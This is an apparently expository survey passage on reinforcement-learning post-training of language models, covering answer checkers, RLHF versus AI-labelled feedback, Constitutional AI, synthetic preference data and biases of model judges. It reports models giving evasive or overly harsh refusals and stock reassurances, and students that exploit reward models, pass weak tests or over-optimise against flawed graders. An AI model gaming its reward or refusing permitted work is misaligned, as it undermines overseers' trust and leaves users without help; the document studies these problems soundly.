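In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model reasons poorly in the language of the task. They cite a 2025 critique by Liu and colleagues for the view that RL works well if a model already reasons well enough. The models they tested did much worse at mathematics in Korean than in English. When prompted to revise wrong solutions, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer 68% of the time in English and 35% in Korean.

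The researchers trained three models with the same kind of RL as R1-Zero. They then gave each model 100 Korean problems from each of two sets, along with its own earlier wrong solutions. In a second experiment, before RL, they adjusted 100 of the internal units most important for processing Korean, using up to 1,000 solutions by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that showed self-correction while moving from English to Korean. The table gives the share of cases in which the model corrected itself.

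| Model | Korean problems | RL alone | Preparation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Grade school | 4% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 6% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Grade school | 7% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3 8B | Grade school | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 8B | MATH | 29% | 68% |

RL alone produced little self-correction. But the preparation both taught the models to reason in Korean and gave them corrections by stronger models, so the experiment does not show which of the two made RL effective. Other ways of fine-tuning Llama on the same solutions led to less self-correction after RL, which suggests that the examples were not enough by themselves.

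Kim and colleagues attribute Qwen3's 4% to its ability to solve most grade-school problems without a correction. This seems to conflict with their description of the test, which used problems the model had got wrong at first.

### Problems and mistakes a checker misses

A checker gives the student nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. If all 16 of R1-Zero's outputs are wrong in the same way, with equal rewards, none has an advantage over the others. For a problem that the student solves 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is

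1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%.

At a success rate of 0.1%, it is only 1.6%.

STaR's hints were meant to solve this problem, but in grade-school maths they added solutions to only 0.5% of the training questions. Zelikman and colleagues also found that GPT-2 was too weak to start improving this way, even on arithmetic. Corrections from a person or a stronger model are still useful on such problems.

The checker can also accept bad reasoning. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. For some right answers, the model asserted that its chosen option fitted the question without explaining why. The researchers made the model's outputs more random to get more right answers, but this also produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the model's working became meaningless and it stopped improving. DeepSeek's RL data included 22,000 science questions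 with four to eight options, which a model could also get right by guessing.

A student may also learn to exploit the checker, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen students exploit them in long training runs. Fixed rules are harder to exploit, but a bad answer can still pass a weak test. One exercise in MBPP is to write a function that identifies non-prime numbers, with tests for 2, 10 and 35. A function that calls every number except 2 non-prime would pass all three.

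### The work that people still do

When software checks the answers, people prepare problems and tests instead of judging outputs. DeepSeek's RL data included 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, each of which needed a reference answer for the software to check against. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. The need for automatic checks therefore limits which problems the model can train on.

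For 7,655 programming-contest problems without public tests, DeepSeek had a model write programs that generated tests. The developers then used correct contest entries to find invalid tests, and kept tests that exposed faults in incorrect entries. This filtering depended on already having both kinds of entry.

People also have to write questions with one clear answer. In one CommonsenseQA question, Billy buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France, and the student has to say where he might be. The options include an airport and a train station, but the answer key lists only the train station as correct, so a student that gives a good reason for the airport gets no credit.

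People also have to decide what to reward. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning in a single language because people found the result easier to read, even though the reward slightly reduced the model's performance. To prepare R1's first training examples, human labellers rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style. A model then rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked the results.

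A reference answer can be used many more times than a written correction. R1-Zero's training sampled 16 outputs per question and made 1.6 passes through the data, so it used each reference answer about 26 times. Reference answers also remain valid when the student's mistakes change. If an expert takes as long to write a problem and its answer as to write a correction, 10,000 problems with answers cost the same as one round of corrections in the earlier budget. The developer can use the same problems for five rounds of training but would have to buy new corrections for each round.

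But once the student has improved enough to get all 16 outputs for a problem right, their rewards are equal again and it learns nothing more from that problem. People then have to find or write harder ones.

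## Replacing human judgments where no answer key exists

Condolence letters, summaries and advice have no reference answers. Software can't check them the way it checks the tank problem, so developers have mostly trained models for these tasks on preference labels from people. A model can supply such a label for a few cents or less. Models trained on another model's choices have often done as well as those trained on people's choices, although the experiments leave some doubt about why.

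### From a preference label to a trained model

The older way to use preference labels begins with a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to request x, and call the preferred answer y₁ and the other one y₂. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, start from a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, in which only the difference between the scores matters:

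probability that a labeller prefers y₁ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If the scores are 2 and 1, the formula predicts that a labeller will choose the first answer 73% of the time. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the labeller's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first answer and 1.31 if not. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change the predictions or the loss, so the scores can rank answers to the same request but can't show whether any of them is good.

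The student then writes answers, and RL raises the average of

r(x, y) − τ D(p_S ‖ p_O).

As in SCoRe, D is the KL divergence between the student and its original version, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is necessary because the reward model is only an estimate. As the student changes, it writes answers unlike any the labellers compared, and training favours those the reward model overrates. Liu, Shi and Sun mention repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical results.

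DPO skips the reward model and trains the student on the pairs directly. Its loss is

−log σ(β [log(p_S(y₁) / p_O(y₁)) − log(p_S(y₂) / p_O(y₂))]).

Before training, the student is the same as the original model, so the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the other answer by 3. The loss falls to 0.47. It would fall by the same amount if the log-probability of the preferred answer dropped by 1 and that of the other dropped by 6, so DPO can make a good answer less likely as long as the log-probability of the worse one drops more.

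Both procedures work in the same way whether a person or a model made the choice.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why, without any human labels for harm. In their place, the researchers at Anthropic wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. In the first stage, a model that people had trained only to be helpful revised its own answers:

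1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke something harmful.
2. Software picks a principle at random and asks the model to critique its answer accordingly.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the faults.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The model then wrote in its critique that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and it revised its answer to advise against it for the same reasons.

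The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were less reliable, and those from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were often inaccurate or exaggerated. Skipping the critique made no noticeable difference for large models, though critiques helped small ones. The training examples left out both the critique and the harmful first answer, so the student learned to give a better answer from the start but got no practice in retracting a bad one.

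The second stage used preference labels. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A second model received the conversation, both answers and a randomly chosen principle, such as to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities that this model gave to "A" and "B" as the label. Training on these probabilities worked much better than training on a plain choice of A or B. When the labelling model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the researchers got the best results by forcing them into the range from 40% to 60%.

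The process still used a large number of human labels:

| Input | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | None | 182,831 |
| Prompts meant to provoke harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons to evaluate the finished models | 18,409 | None |

People also wrote the principles and the worked examples in the prompts. The AI labels replaced only the harmlessness comparisons. Scheurer and colleagues measured 61.5 seconds for a person to compare two short summaries. At that rate, the harmlessness comparisons would have taken people about 3,100 hours and cost about $97,000 at $31 an hour.

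Hired raters judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it lost little helpfulness. But the test put the human labels at a disadvantage, because they reflected a somewhat different goal from the one it measured. The people who made them had looked for the less harmful answer, which rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". The raters in the new test had instructions to prefer an answer that explained its objection when both were equally harmless. Written principles make it easier to change the goal, because a developer can rewrite a sentence and run the labelling again instead of hiring people for another round.

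Too much RL on the AI labels made the model too harsh or led it to add stock reassurances to most of its refusals. Bai and colleagues reduced this by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction. A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), showed that principles aimed at particular problem traits can produce a preference model that discourages those traits. It also tested a single general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

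### The same answers with human and AI labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared AI labels with human ones by keeping the requests and answers the same and changing only the source of the labels. RLHF stands for RL from human feedback and RLAIF for RL from AI feedback. The researchers took three existing sets of human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and two of conversations, and had the largest version of PaLM 2 label the same pairs again. They then trained one reward model on each set of labels and one student with each reward model. The students and reward models were all PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest version.

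For the summaries, the labelling model first explained which of two was better, and software then read the probabilities it gave to answering "1" or "2". Because models tend to favour an answer for its position, the software repeated this with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results. If the model gave a summary a 90% probability of being better when it came first and 70% when it came second, the label was 80%.

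The AI labels matched the human choice for 78.0% of summary pairs, at most 69.1% of pairs labelled for helpfulness and at most 72.1% of pairs labelled for harmlessness. An earlier study estimated that two people agree on 73% to 77% of the summary pairs. But Lee and colleagues tested the model only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which probably raised its agreement rate.

Three people then compared the students' answers to each new request. Both training methods made the summaries longer, which raters tend to like, so the researchers also estimated the results for answers of equal length.

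| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries of equal length | Helpful conversation | Conversation of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Each percentage is the share of comparisons won by the model named first. The two kinds of labels did equally well, within the margin of error. For summaries, length accounted for more than half of the apparent advantage over the starting model, but its effect was about the same for both kinds of labels.

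Raters found that 88% of answers from the student trained on AI labels were harmless, compared with 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model. They judged only whether each answer was harmful, so a student could have scored well by giving useless answers.

The reward model trained on human labels predicted human choices better than the one trained on AI labels. It was right on 79.3% of new summary pairs, compared with 74.2%, and on 76.0% of helpfulness pairs, compared with 67.8%. The students nevertheless performed alike, so agreement with human labels does not fully predict how useful a set of labels will be. Lee and colleagues conclude that the best test is to train a student and have people judge its answers.

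The researchers estimate that an AI label costs $0.06, based on GPT-4's 2023 prices, and a human label $0.67, based on Google Cloud's prices for classifying text. Labelling the 92,000 summary comparisons would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with humans. The estimate excludes the cost of training human labellers and the higher pay of experts, whom the researchers still recommend for preference labels in fields such as medicine and law.

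### Whether the labeller has to be stronger

PaLM 2 Large was far more capable than the student it labelled for. A developer with access to such a model could instead have it write answers and train the student to imitate them, without preference labels or RL. If imitation worked as well, the gains would come from the stronger model and not from the comparisons. Lee and colleagues did not test this. Their starting model had learned to summarize from Reddit users' summaries, which the later comparison with hired labellers' summaries showed to be a weaker standard.

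They did test a labeller the same size as the student, PaLM 2 Extra-Small. It agreed with human choices on only 62.7% of summary pairs, and in 56% of pairs it picked the summary in the same position after the two were swapped. The student trained on its labels still beat the starting model in 68% of comparisons, not significantly below the 71% for the student trained on the large labeller's labels.

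In a further experiment, the researchers removed the reward model. During RL, the labelling model gave each answer a score from 1 to 10. If P(i) is the probability it assigned to score i, the reward was

1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10),

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. This keeps the judgments on-policy, because the labelling model reads what the student is writing now, whereas a reward model learned from earlier answers. With a small labeller, the summaries beat the starting model's in 74% of comparisons, or 65% at equal length. For helpful conversation, the student began as an exact copy of the labeller and ended up winning 66% of comparisons against its original version. The gains in that case can't have come from a stronger labeller. They were still gains for a very small model in 2023, which had plenty of room to improve.

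### What a fixed budget buys

Lee and colleagues used equal numbers of human and AI labels, although an AI label cost about a tenth as much as a human one. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) had already provided a framework for simulating human feedback, which let researchers develop training methods much more cheaply. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked how the two kinds of label compare when a developer spends the same amount on each.

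They trained pretrained versions of Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One task was to answer general requests helpfully and the other was to summarise Reddit posts. The human data came from existing collections, including HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and OpenAI's comparisons for summaries. The researchers produced the synthetic data as follows:

1. Software picks an invented persona, such as a person with a particular job.
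2. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, which other researchers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, writes a conversation or a post for that persona, and then two candidate answers or summaries.
3. Qwen3-32B compares the two candidates 32 times, in random order, and the majority decides.
4. Software discards ties.

The researchers used LoRA to train each student, first with SFT to imitate the winning answers and then with DPO on the pairs. A third model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the student's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test requests.

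A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, and nearly all of that paid for the 32 votes on each pair. Writing all the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, while judging them cost $1,052.67. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a pair agreed with the majority, so a single vote would usually have given the same label. With one vote, a helpfulness pair would have cost about $0.0005.

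For a human pair, the researchers assumed $1.30. The table shows how many pairs each budget buys at these prices.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Synthetic data did at least as well as every human source at each budget up to $1,000. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, and for summaries within the first $100. After that the student models stopped improving or got worse. Olmo's win rate for helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that more data from the same small writer and the same judge adds little new, in which case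 a stronger writer might raise the limit.

Training on human data improved the models slowly and cost much more than using synthetic data. With $13,000 of HelpSteer3 data, Llama and Qwen beat their best synthetic-data results on helpfulness, but Olmo did not. On summaries, none of the three models beat its best synthetic-data result. Qwen's win rate there fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human pairs, then returned to 42% after 6,000 and reached 53% after 12,000, which cost $15,600.

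Other human data performed much worse than HelpSteer3. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset takes its labels from Reddit comment scores, which depend on humour and timing as well as helpfulness. All three models performed worse after training on it than before. Lee and colleagues had also found no meaningful gain from this dataset after adjusting for length, whether people's votes or a model supplied the labels.

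Mixing human and synthetic data did not help either. The researchers split a $13,000 budget between the two, spending 95% to 99% on human data. For helpfulness, even the 95% split contained about 9,500 human pairs and 64,000 synthetic ones, because synthetic pairs are so cheap. The average result never beat the better of the two pure sources. On summaries, Llama scored 52% to 56% with the mixtures, 59% with human data alone and 72% at its best with synthetic data alone. Students trained on the mixture wrote summaries averaging 37 tokens, compared with 92 for synthetic data and 213 for human data, so mixing the sources did not produce an intermediate length.

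Lee and colleagues got a similar result for summaries. A student trained on both human and AI labels beat the starting model in 71% of comparisons, against 74% with human labels alone. The difference could be due to chance. Both experiments used all the data in one training run, so they don't rule out more selective ways to combine the sources, such as asking people only about the pairs that are difficult for a model.

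### The price of a human pair

The $1.30 figure comes from a project in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. The researchers reported paying workers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 conversations, or roughly $1.30 to $1.55 each. None of the human data in the experiment came from that project. At $31 an hour, $1.30 buys two and a half minutes of work, and at the $105 an hour that Mercor reports for its experts, it buys 45 seconds. HelpSteer3 examples average more than 1,000 tokens, and reading one carefully takes longer than either amount of time allows.

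Banerjee and colleagues tried prices from $1.00 to $1.60 a pair and reached the same conclusions. A realistic price for careful work could be much higher. At $5 a pair, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $50,000, and human data would need a correspondingly larger budget to match synthetic data. Errors in the price therefore probably don't change the finding that synthetic data is the better buy for a small budget.

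### What the win rates compare

The study's win rates do not show that a model's preferences are as good as a person's, because Banerjee and colleagues compared datasets that differ in their requests, answers and the models that wrote them, as well as in their labels. Lee and colleagues changed only the labels. Even with similar numbers of pairs, the synthetic summaries seem to have had the advantage. Most of the gain came from the first 5,200 synthetic pairs, and 10,000 human pairs never matched the synthetic pairs' results. Something other than price must explain this, and the labels are only one possibility.

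Another is the imitation stage. The students had only been pretrained, and the synthetic answers came from a model that already knew how to respond as an assistant. A student could learn a lot from imitating those answers even if software had picked the winners at random. The win rates are for students that had completed both stages, so they don't show how much the labels added. A run with random labels would measure that contribution, and its data would cost about $16 instead of $1,068.

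The smallest human datasets were also barely enough to train on. With 16 examples per update and two passes through the data, 76 human pairs allow about ten updates in each stage, while the 9,800 synthetic pairs that cost the same allow more than 1,200. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that these human datasets are too small for meaningful training, so they added the $13,000 level.

The synthetic data also resembled the test more closely in some ways. For helpfulness, the test requests came from Anthropic's human comparisons, and the synthetic conversations imitated their format and length. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers report that training on Anthropic's own data worked less well than training on HelpSteer3. (This conflicts with an appendix, according to which they used Anthropic's data only for the test and as a template.) For summaries, the judge that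 labelled the synthetic data and the judge that scored the test had prompts with much of the same wording. Both prompts emphasized coverage, accuracy and coherence over polished sentences. The people who labelled OpenAI's summaries years earlier had different instructions.

### How well people checked the judge

A model decided every win and loss in the study. To check it, two of the authors each labelled 50 comparisons per task.

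| Pair of judges | Agreement on helpfulness | Agreement on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| First author and second author | 80% | 60% |
| First author and gpt-oss-20b | 72% | 78% |
| Second author and gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 66% |

The model agreed with each author about as often as the authors agreed with each other. But with 50 comparisons, a measured agreement of 72% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 83%. The authors used the same instructions as the model, but they also knew the purpose of the study.

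For summaries, the two authors agreed on 30 of the 50 comparisons. Two people who tossed coins would agree at least that often about one time in ten. The researchers also report Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance. If p is the observed agreement and q the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q).

κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the two authors' κ for summaries was 0.21. They therefore agreed too little for their judgments to show whether the judge is right. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with the judge on 84% of comparisons for helpfulness and 66% for summaries. Using a second model adds many more comparisons to the check, but it would not reveal a preference that both models share.

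Random mistakes by the judge would mostly pull all the win rates towards 50% and leave their order unchanged. A bias towards the style of synthetic data would be more serious, because it would favour the students trained on that data. To detect this bias, people would have to judge a few hundred answers from the students trained on each kind of data. The 50 comparisons are spread across many training runs, with only a handful for each. At Banerjee and colleagues' price, 1,000 human comparisons would cost $1,300, a tenth of the $13,000 they assumed for 10,000 human pairs.

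The results for helpfulness are more convincing, because people agreed more often on which answer was better and synthetic data costing a few hundred dollars produced large gains. A developer who wants to turn a small pretrained model into a basic assistant has good reason to start with synthetic data. The study offers much less guidance for a model that already answers well, whose remaining faults are harder to notice.

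### What a preference label leaves out

In one of the synthetic examples, the user asks why a film crew might not use every type of light in every scene. One answer says in a single sentence that some set-ups may be unnecessary or create unwanted shadows. The other gives more detail about daylight, night scenes and mood, but ends with the stray words "you stated that everyone has needs". Qwen3-32B's votes went to the short answer.

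The stray words are a likely reason, but the label doesn't record it, so a student could instead learn that short answers are better or that examples are unwelcome. A written correction would delete six words from the longer answer and keep the rest, showing the student where the fault is and what to write instead. With enough varied pairs, the coincidences should cancel out and leave the real reasons, which is partly why preference training needs so many labels.

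A label that picks one of two answers carries at most one bit of information, so 10,000 labels carry at most 10,000 bits, about as much as 1,250 characters of plain text. The answers contain far more information, but the labeller does not supply it.

The label also doesn't show which part of an answer deserves the credit. Lee and colleagues' RL gives the reward only after the last token, so one bad sentence lowers the reward for the good sentences around it. A correction record can avoid this with a loss mask, which excludes selected tokens from the training loss.

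Preference labels also can't add information that neither answer contains. If two summaries misstate the same fact, the labeller still has to choose one, and SFT on the winner teaches the student the false statement. Someone writing a correction can supply the right fact if they know it. This disadvantage is smaller when one of the two answers is a correction, but in the teacher experiments described earlier, students usually gained more from imitating the correction than from using it in a preference pair.

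Banerjee and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to explain every vote. Its output for the helpfulness pairs came to 1.3 billion tokens, about 55 times as much text as the conversations. The training used only which answer had won. These explanations could serve as critiques, but a person or a model would still have to check them and write the corrected answers.

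## Errors in model-made labels and how human labels are used to correct them

AI preference labels are cheap enough that a developer can buy far more of them than human labels. The extra labels help with random mistakes, which largely cancel out in a big dataset. But if the labeller makes systematic mistakes, such as favouring longer answers, the student model learns them more firmly from a bigger dataset.

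### Two sets of 1,000 labels

Suppose careful readers prefer the longer answer in 700 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter one in the other 300. A noisy labeller and a biased labeller each label 800 pairs correctly. The noisy labeller's 200 mistakes are spread randomly across all the pairs, while the biased labeller's are all in pairs where the shorter answer is better.

| | Noisy labeller | Biased labeller |
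|---|---|---|
| Correct where the longer answer is better | 560 of 700 | 700 of 700 |
| Correct where the shorter answer is better | 240 of 300 | 100 of 300 |
| The same, with ten times as many pairs | 2,400 of 3,000 | 1,000 of 3,000 |
| Mistakes in 1,000 pairs after a vote of three | About 104 | 200 |

The noisy labeller still picks the shorter answer in four-fifths of the pairs where it is better. The biased labeller picks the longer answer in two-thirds of those pairs, and collecting more of its labels only makes the wrong pattern clearer. Voting doesn't help, because the biased labeller repeats its mistakes. Both labellers are 80% accurate, so a developer who measures only overall accuracy can't tell them apart.

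A textbook chapter published by Manning gives the rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias. Model judges, which score or compare answers, are often very consistent, so their systematic errors are the bigger concern.

### Order, length and formatting

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges in March and April 2026. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge without order bias would choose the answer shown first half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of this. GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B also gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so consistency does not show that a judge is unbiased.

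The order in which a model sees two answers affects its verdict more when the answers are equally good. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) gave such pairs to nine small open models, and swapping the order changed between 40% and 94% of their verdicts. Developers can cancel most of this bias by having the model judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Lee and colleagues did.

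The evidence conflicts on whether answer length affects judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of the 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so an unbiased judge should declare a tie. Another set paired answers with the same content, one with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and one without. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other answer.

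| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, chance could move a length score by up to 0.28, so only Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favour longer answers. Both had correlations close to zero in the larger study. Soumik's test isolates length better, because longer answers in ordinary pairs also differ in content. The instructions that Norman and colleagues gave their judges may also have discouraged them from favouring longer answers.

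The preference for markdown was stronger, and readability alone doesn't seem to explain it. Two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time in a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Model judges have become less biased since the first studies. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) scored their susceptibility to 12 biases, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 35.2 overall, and three models from 2025 scored between 10.2 and 12.3.

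A developer can also introduce bias through the prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a model judge that read example verdicts before accepting or rejecting answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the measured accuracy of the same answers rose by 26.8 points on one set of questions and 15.6 on another. When most were rejections, the measured accuracy did not fall. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge still made mistakes on individual answers.

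### Similar models and shared mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that model judges tend to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of combined text and images also favour their own outputs. However, some of the judges in Soumik's study did not favour their own model family. Even so, a developer who uses a large model to label answers from a smaller model in the same family risks missing the mistakes that both models make.

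Adding judges from other companies helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models was right.

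*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Some of this agreement may come from questions with a wrong answer key, on which every good model will seem to make the same mistake.

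Models can also be confident in the mistakes they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found this for GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The sample is very small, and the overlap between the models' wrong answers was not statistically significant.

### How training exploits a flawed judge

RL makes a judge's bias worse because it rewards whatever raises the judge's score. If a judge scores each answer on its true quality plus two points for every heading, RL rewards the model for adding headings.

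| Stage of training | True quality | Headings | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Middle | 70 | 3 | 76 |
| End | 62 | 12 | 86 |

The score rises throughout, but quality peaks in the middle and then falls. This is called over-optimisation.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RL to write short stories, which another copy of the same model graded. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert and also scored the stories. The scores Opus gave rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps.

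The researchers also trained a student directly on Claude's scores, which raised those scores by 39 points out of 100. Training on the weak grader's scores achieved at most 8% of this improvement. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research, this share was 39%.

Ye and Benton explain the initial gain with an approximation. For one small training step,

change in the expert's average score ≈ η × average of (R × A).

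R is the expert's score for an output, A is how far the grader's score for that output is above its average for the same task, and η is the step size. If the expert and the grader tend to favour the same outputs, the change is positive. They agree less as training changes the student's outputs. The approximation is rough, and in some runs the expert's scores fell while they were still positively correlated with the grader's.

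The expert was also a model, so these experiments don't show what people would have thought of the stories. Bai and colleagues did see a similar problem themselves, when too much RL on AI labels led to harsh answers and stock reassurances.

### Human bias and disagreement

Human labels are imperfect. Lambert warns that people can give too much weight to the beginning of an answer, reward flattery, and favour long or heavily formatted answers. Training can pass these biases on to the model.

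Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared human feedback with the scores of several reward models and found little or no agreement on more than 25% of the dataset. They attribute the unreliable labels to mislabelling, subjective preferences and other causes. Because the reward models can also be wrong, this figure doesn't measure human error alone.

People can disagree about which answer is better without anyone making a mistake. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that standard preference training treats each label as a random draw from a population's preferences. If 70% of people prefer the first answer, two randomly chosen people agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A judge that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time, which is more often than two people agree with each other, but its labels never represent the minority's preference.

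The best judges now do well by this standard. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with experts in 84.8% of comparisons where the expert chose a winner, but its Cohen's κ was only 0.49. The κ figure probably includes ties, because 84.8% agreement would give a κ of about 0.70 if both positions won equally often. On questions with objectively correct answers, Claude's agreement was 95.6% and its κ was 0.88, which suggests that much of the remaining disagreement is about taste.

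Removing a judge's bias can also make the judge worse. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), length correlated at 0.79 with human ratings on one set of summaries, and correcting the judge for length made it worse at picking the best ones. The correction helped only where people did not share the judge's preference. A developer therefore needs at least some human labels to know which preferences to correct.

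### Sending doubtful cases to people

A developer can reserve human labels for the comparisons that a model is likely to label incorrectly. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a router that sends each comparison to either a person or a model.

Suppose an AI labeller is right on 80% of 10,000 pairs, and the developer can afford 1,000 human labels, which we assume are always right. Replacing 1,000 random AI labels with human ones raises accuracy to 82%. If a router instead finds 1,000 pairs on which the AI labeller is right only half the time, replacing those labels raises accuracy to 85%.

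Huang, Qiu and Sala tested routing with a model in place of the human. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short programs that score answers by simple rules, and software used 500 labelled examples from each dataset to select and combine the best ones. A language model judged the pairs that the programs were uncertain about. For most combinations with small models, accuracy was highest when the programs sent 32% to 42% of the pairs to the model. Combining the programs with OLMo-2 7B was five points more accurate than using OLMo-2 7B alone, and ran 2.9 times as fast. One of the five test datasets came from *Hybrid Preferences*.

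Uncertainty is a poor guide to systematic errors, because a biased judge may be confident when it is wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method that could fail for this reason. It trains a reward model on AI labels and looks for labels that contradict the general pattern. It reverses the most extreme of these without human review and sends the next most doubtful ones to people. This works if the general pattern is right. If the labels came from the biased labeller in the first example, the 100 correct choices of a shorter answer would contradict the pattern, and the method might reverse them.

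Ye and Benton tried to pick the most informative outputs by selecting those on which the grader's scores varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method improved the grader more than random selection did.

Evidence from human labellers is also scarce. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) and *ActiveDPO* (2025) both test ways to choose informative pairs, but the first gets its labels from a language model and the second from a reward model trained on human labels. Their results therefore don't reflect the inconsistency of a person who sees each pair once.

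### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

People can label a representative sample so that the developer can measure the AI labeller's bias and subtract it. Suppose the AI labeller chose the longer answer in 90% of 1,000 pairs. People then label a random 100 of those pairs and choose the longer answer in 70, while the AI labeller chose it in 90. The measured bias is 20 percentage points, and subtracting it from 90% gives an estimate of 70% for all 1,000 pairs.

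This estimate has a standard error of about 4.1 points, compared with 4.6 for the 100 human labels alone, so the 1,000 AI labels add little. If the AI labeller disagreed with people on only 5% of pairs, the standard error would be about 2.5 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly concludes that, when measuring a model's success rate, a corrected judge can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone, and that the advantage grows with the judge's accuracy.

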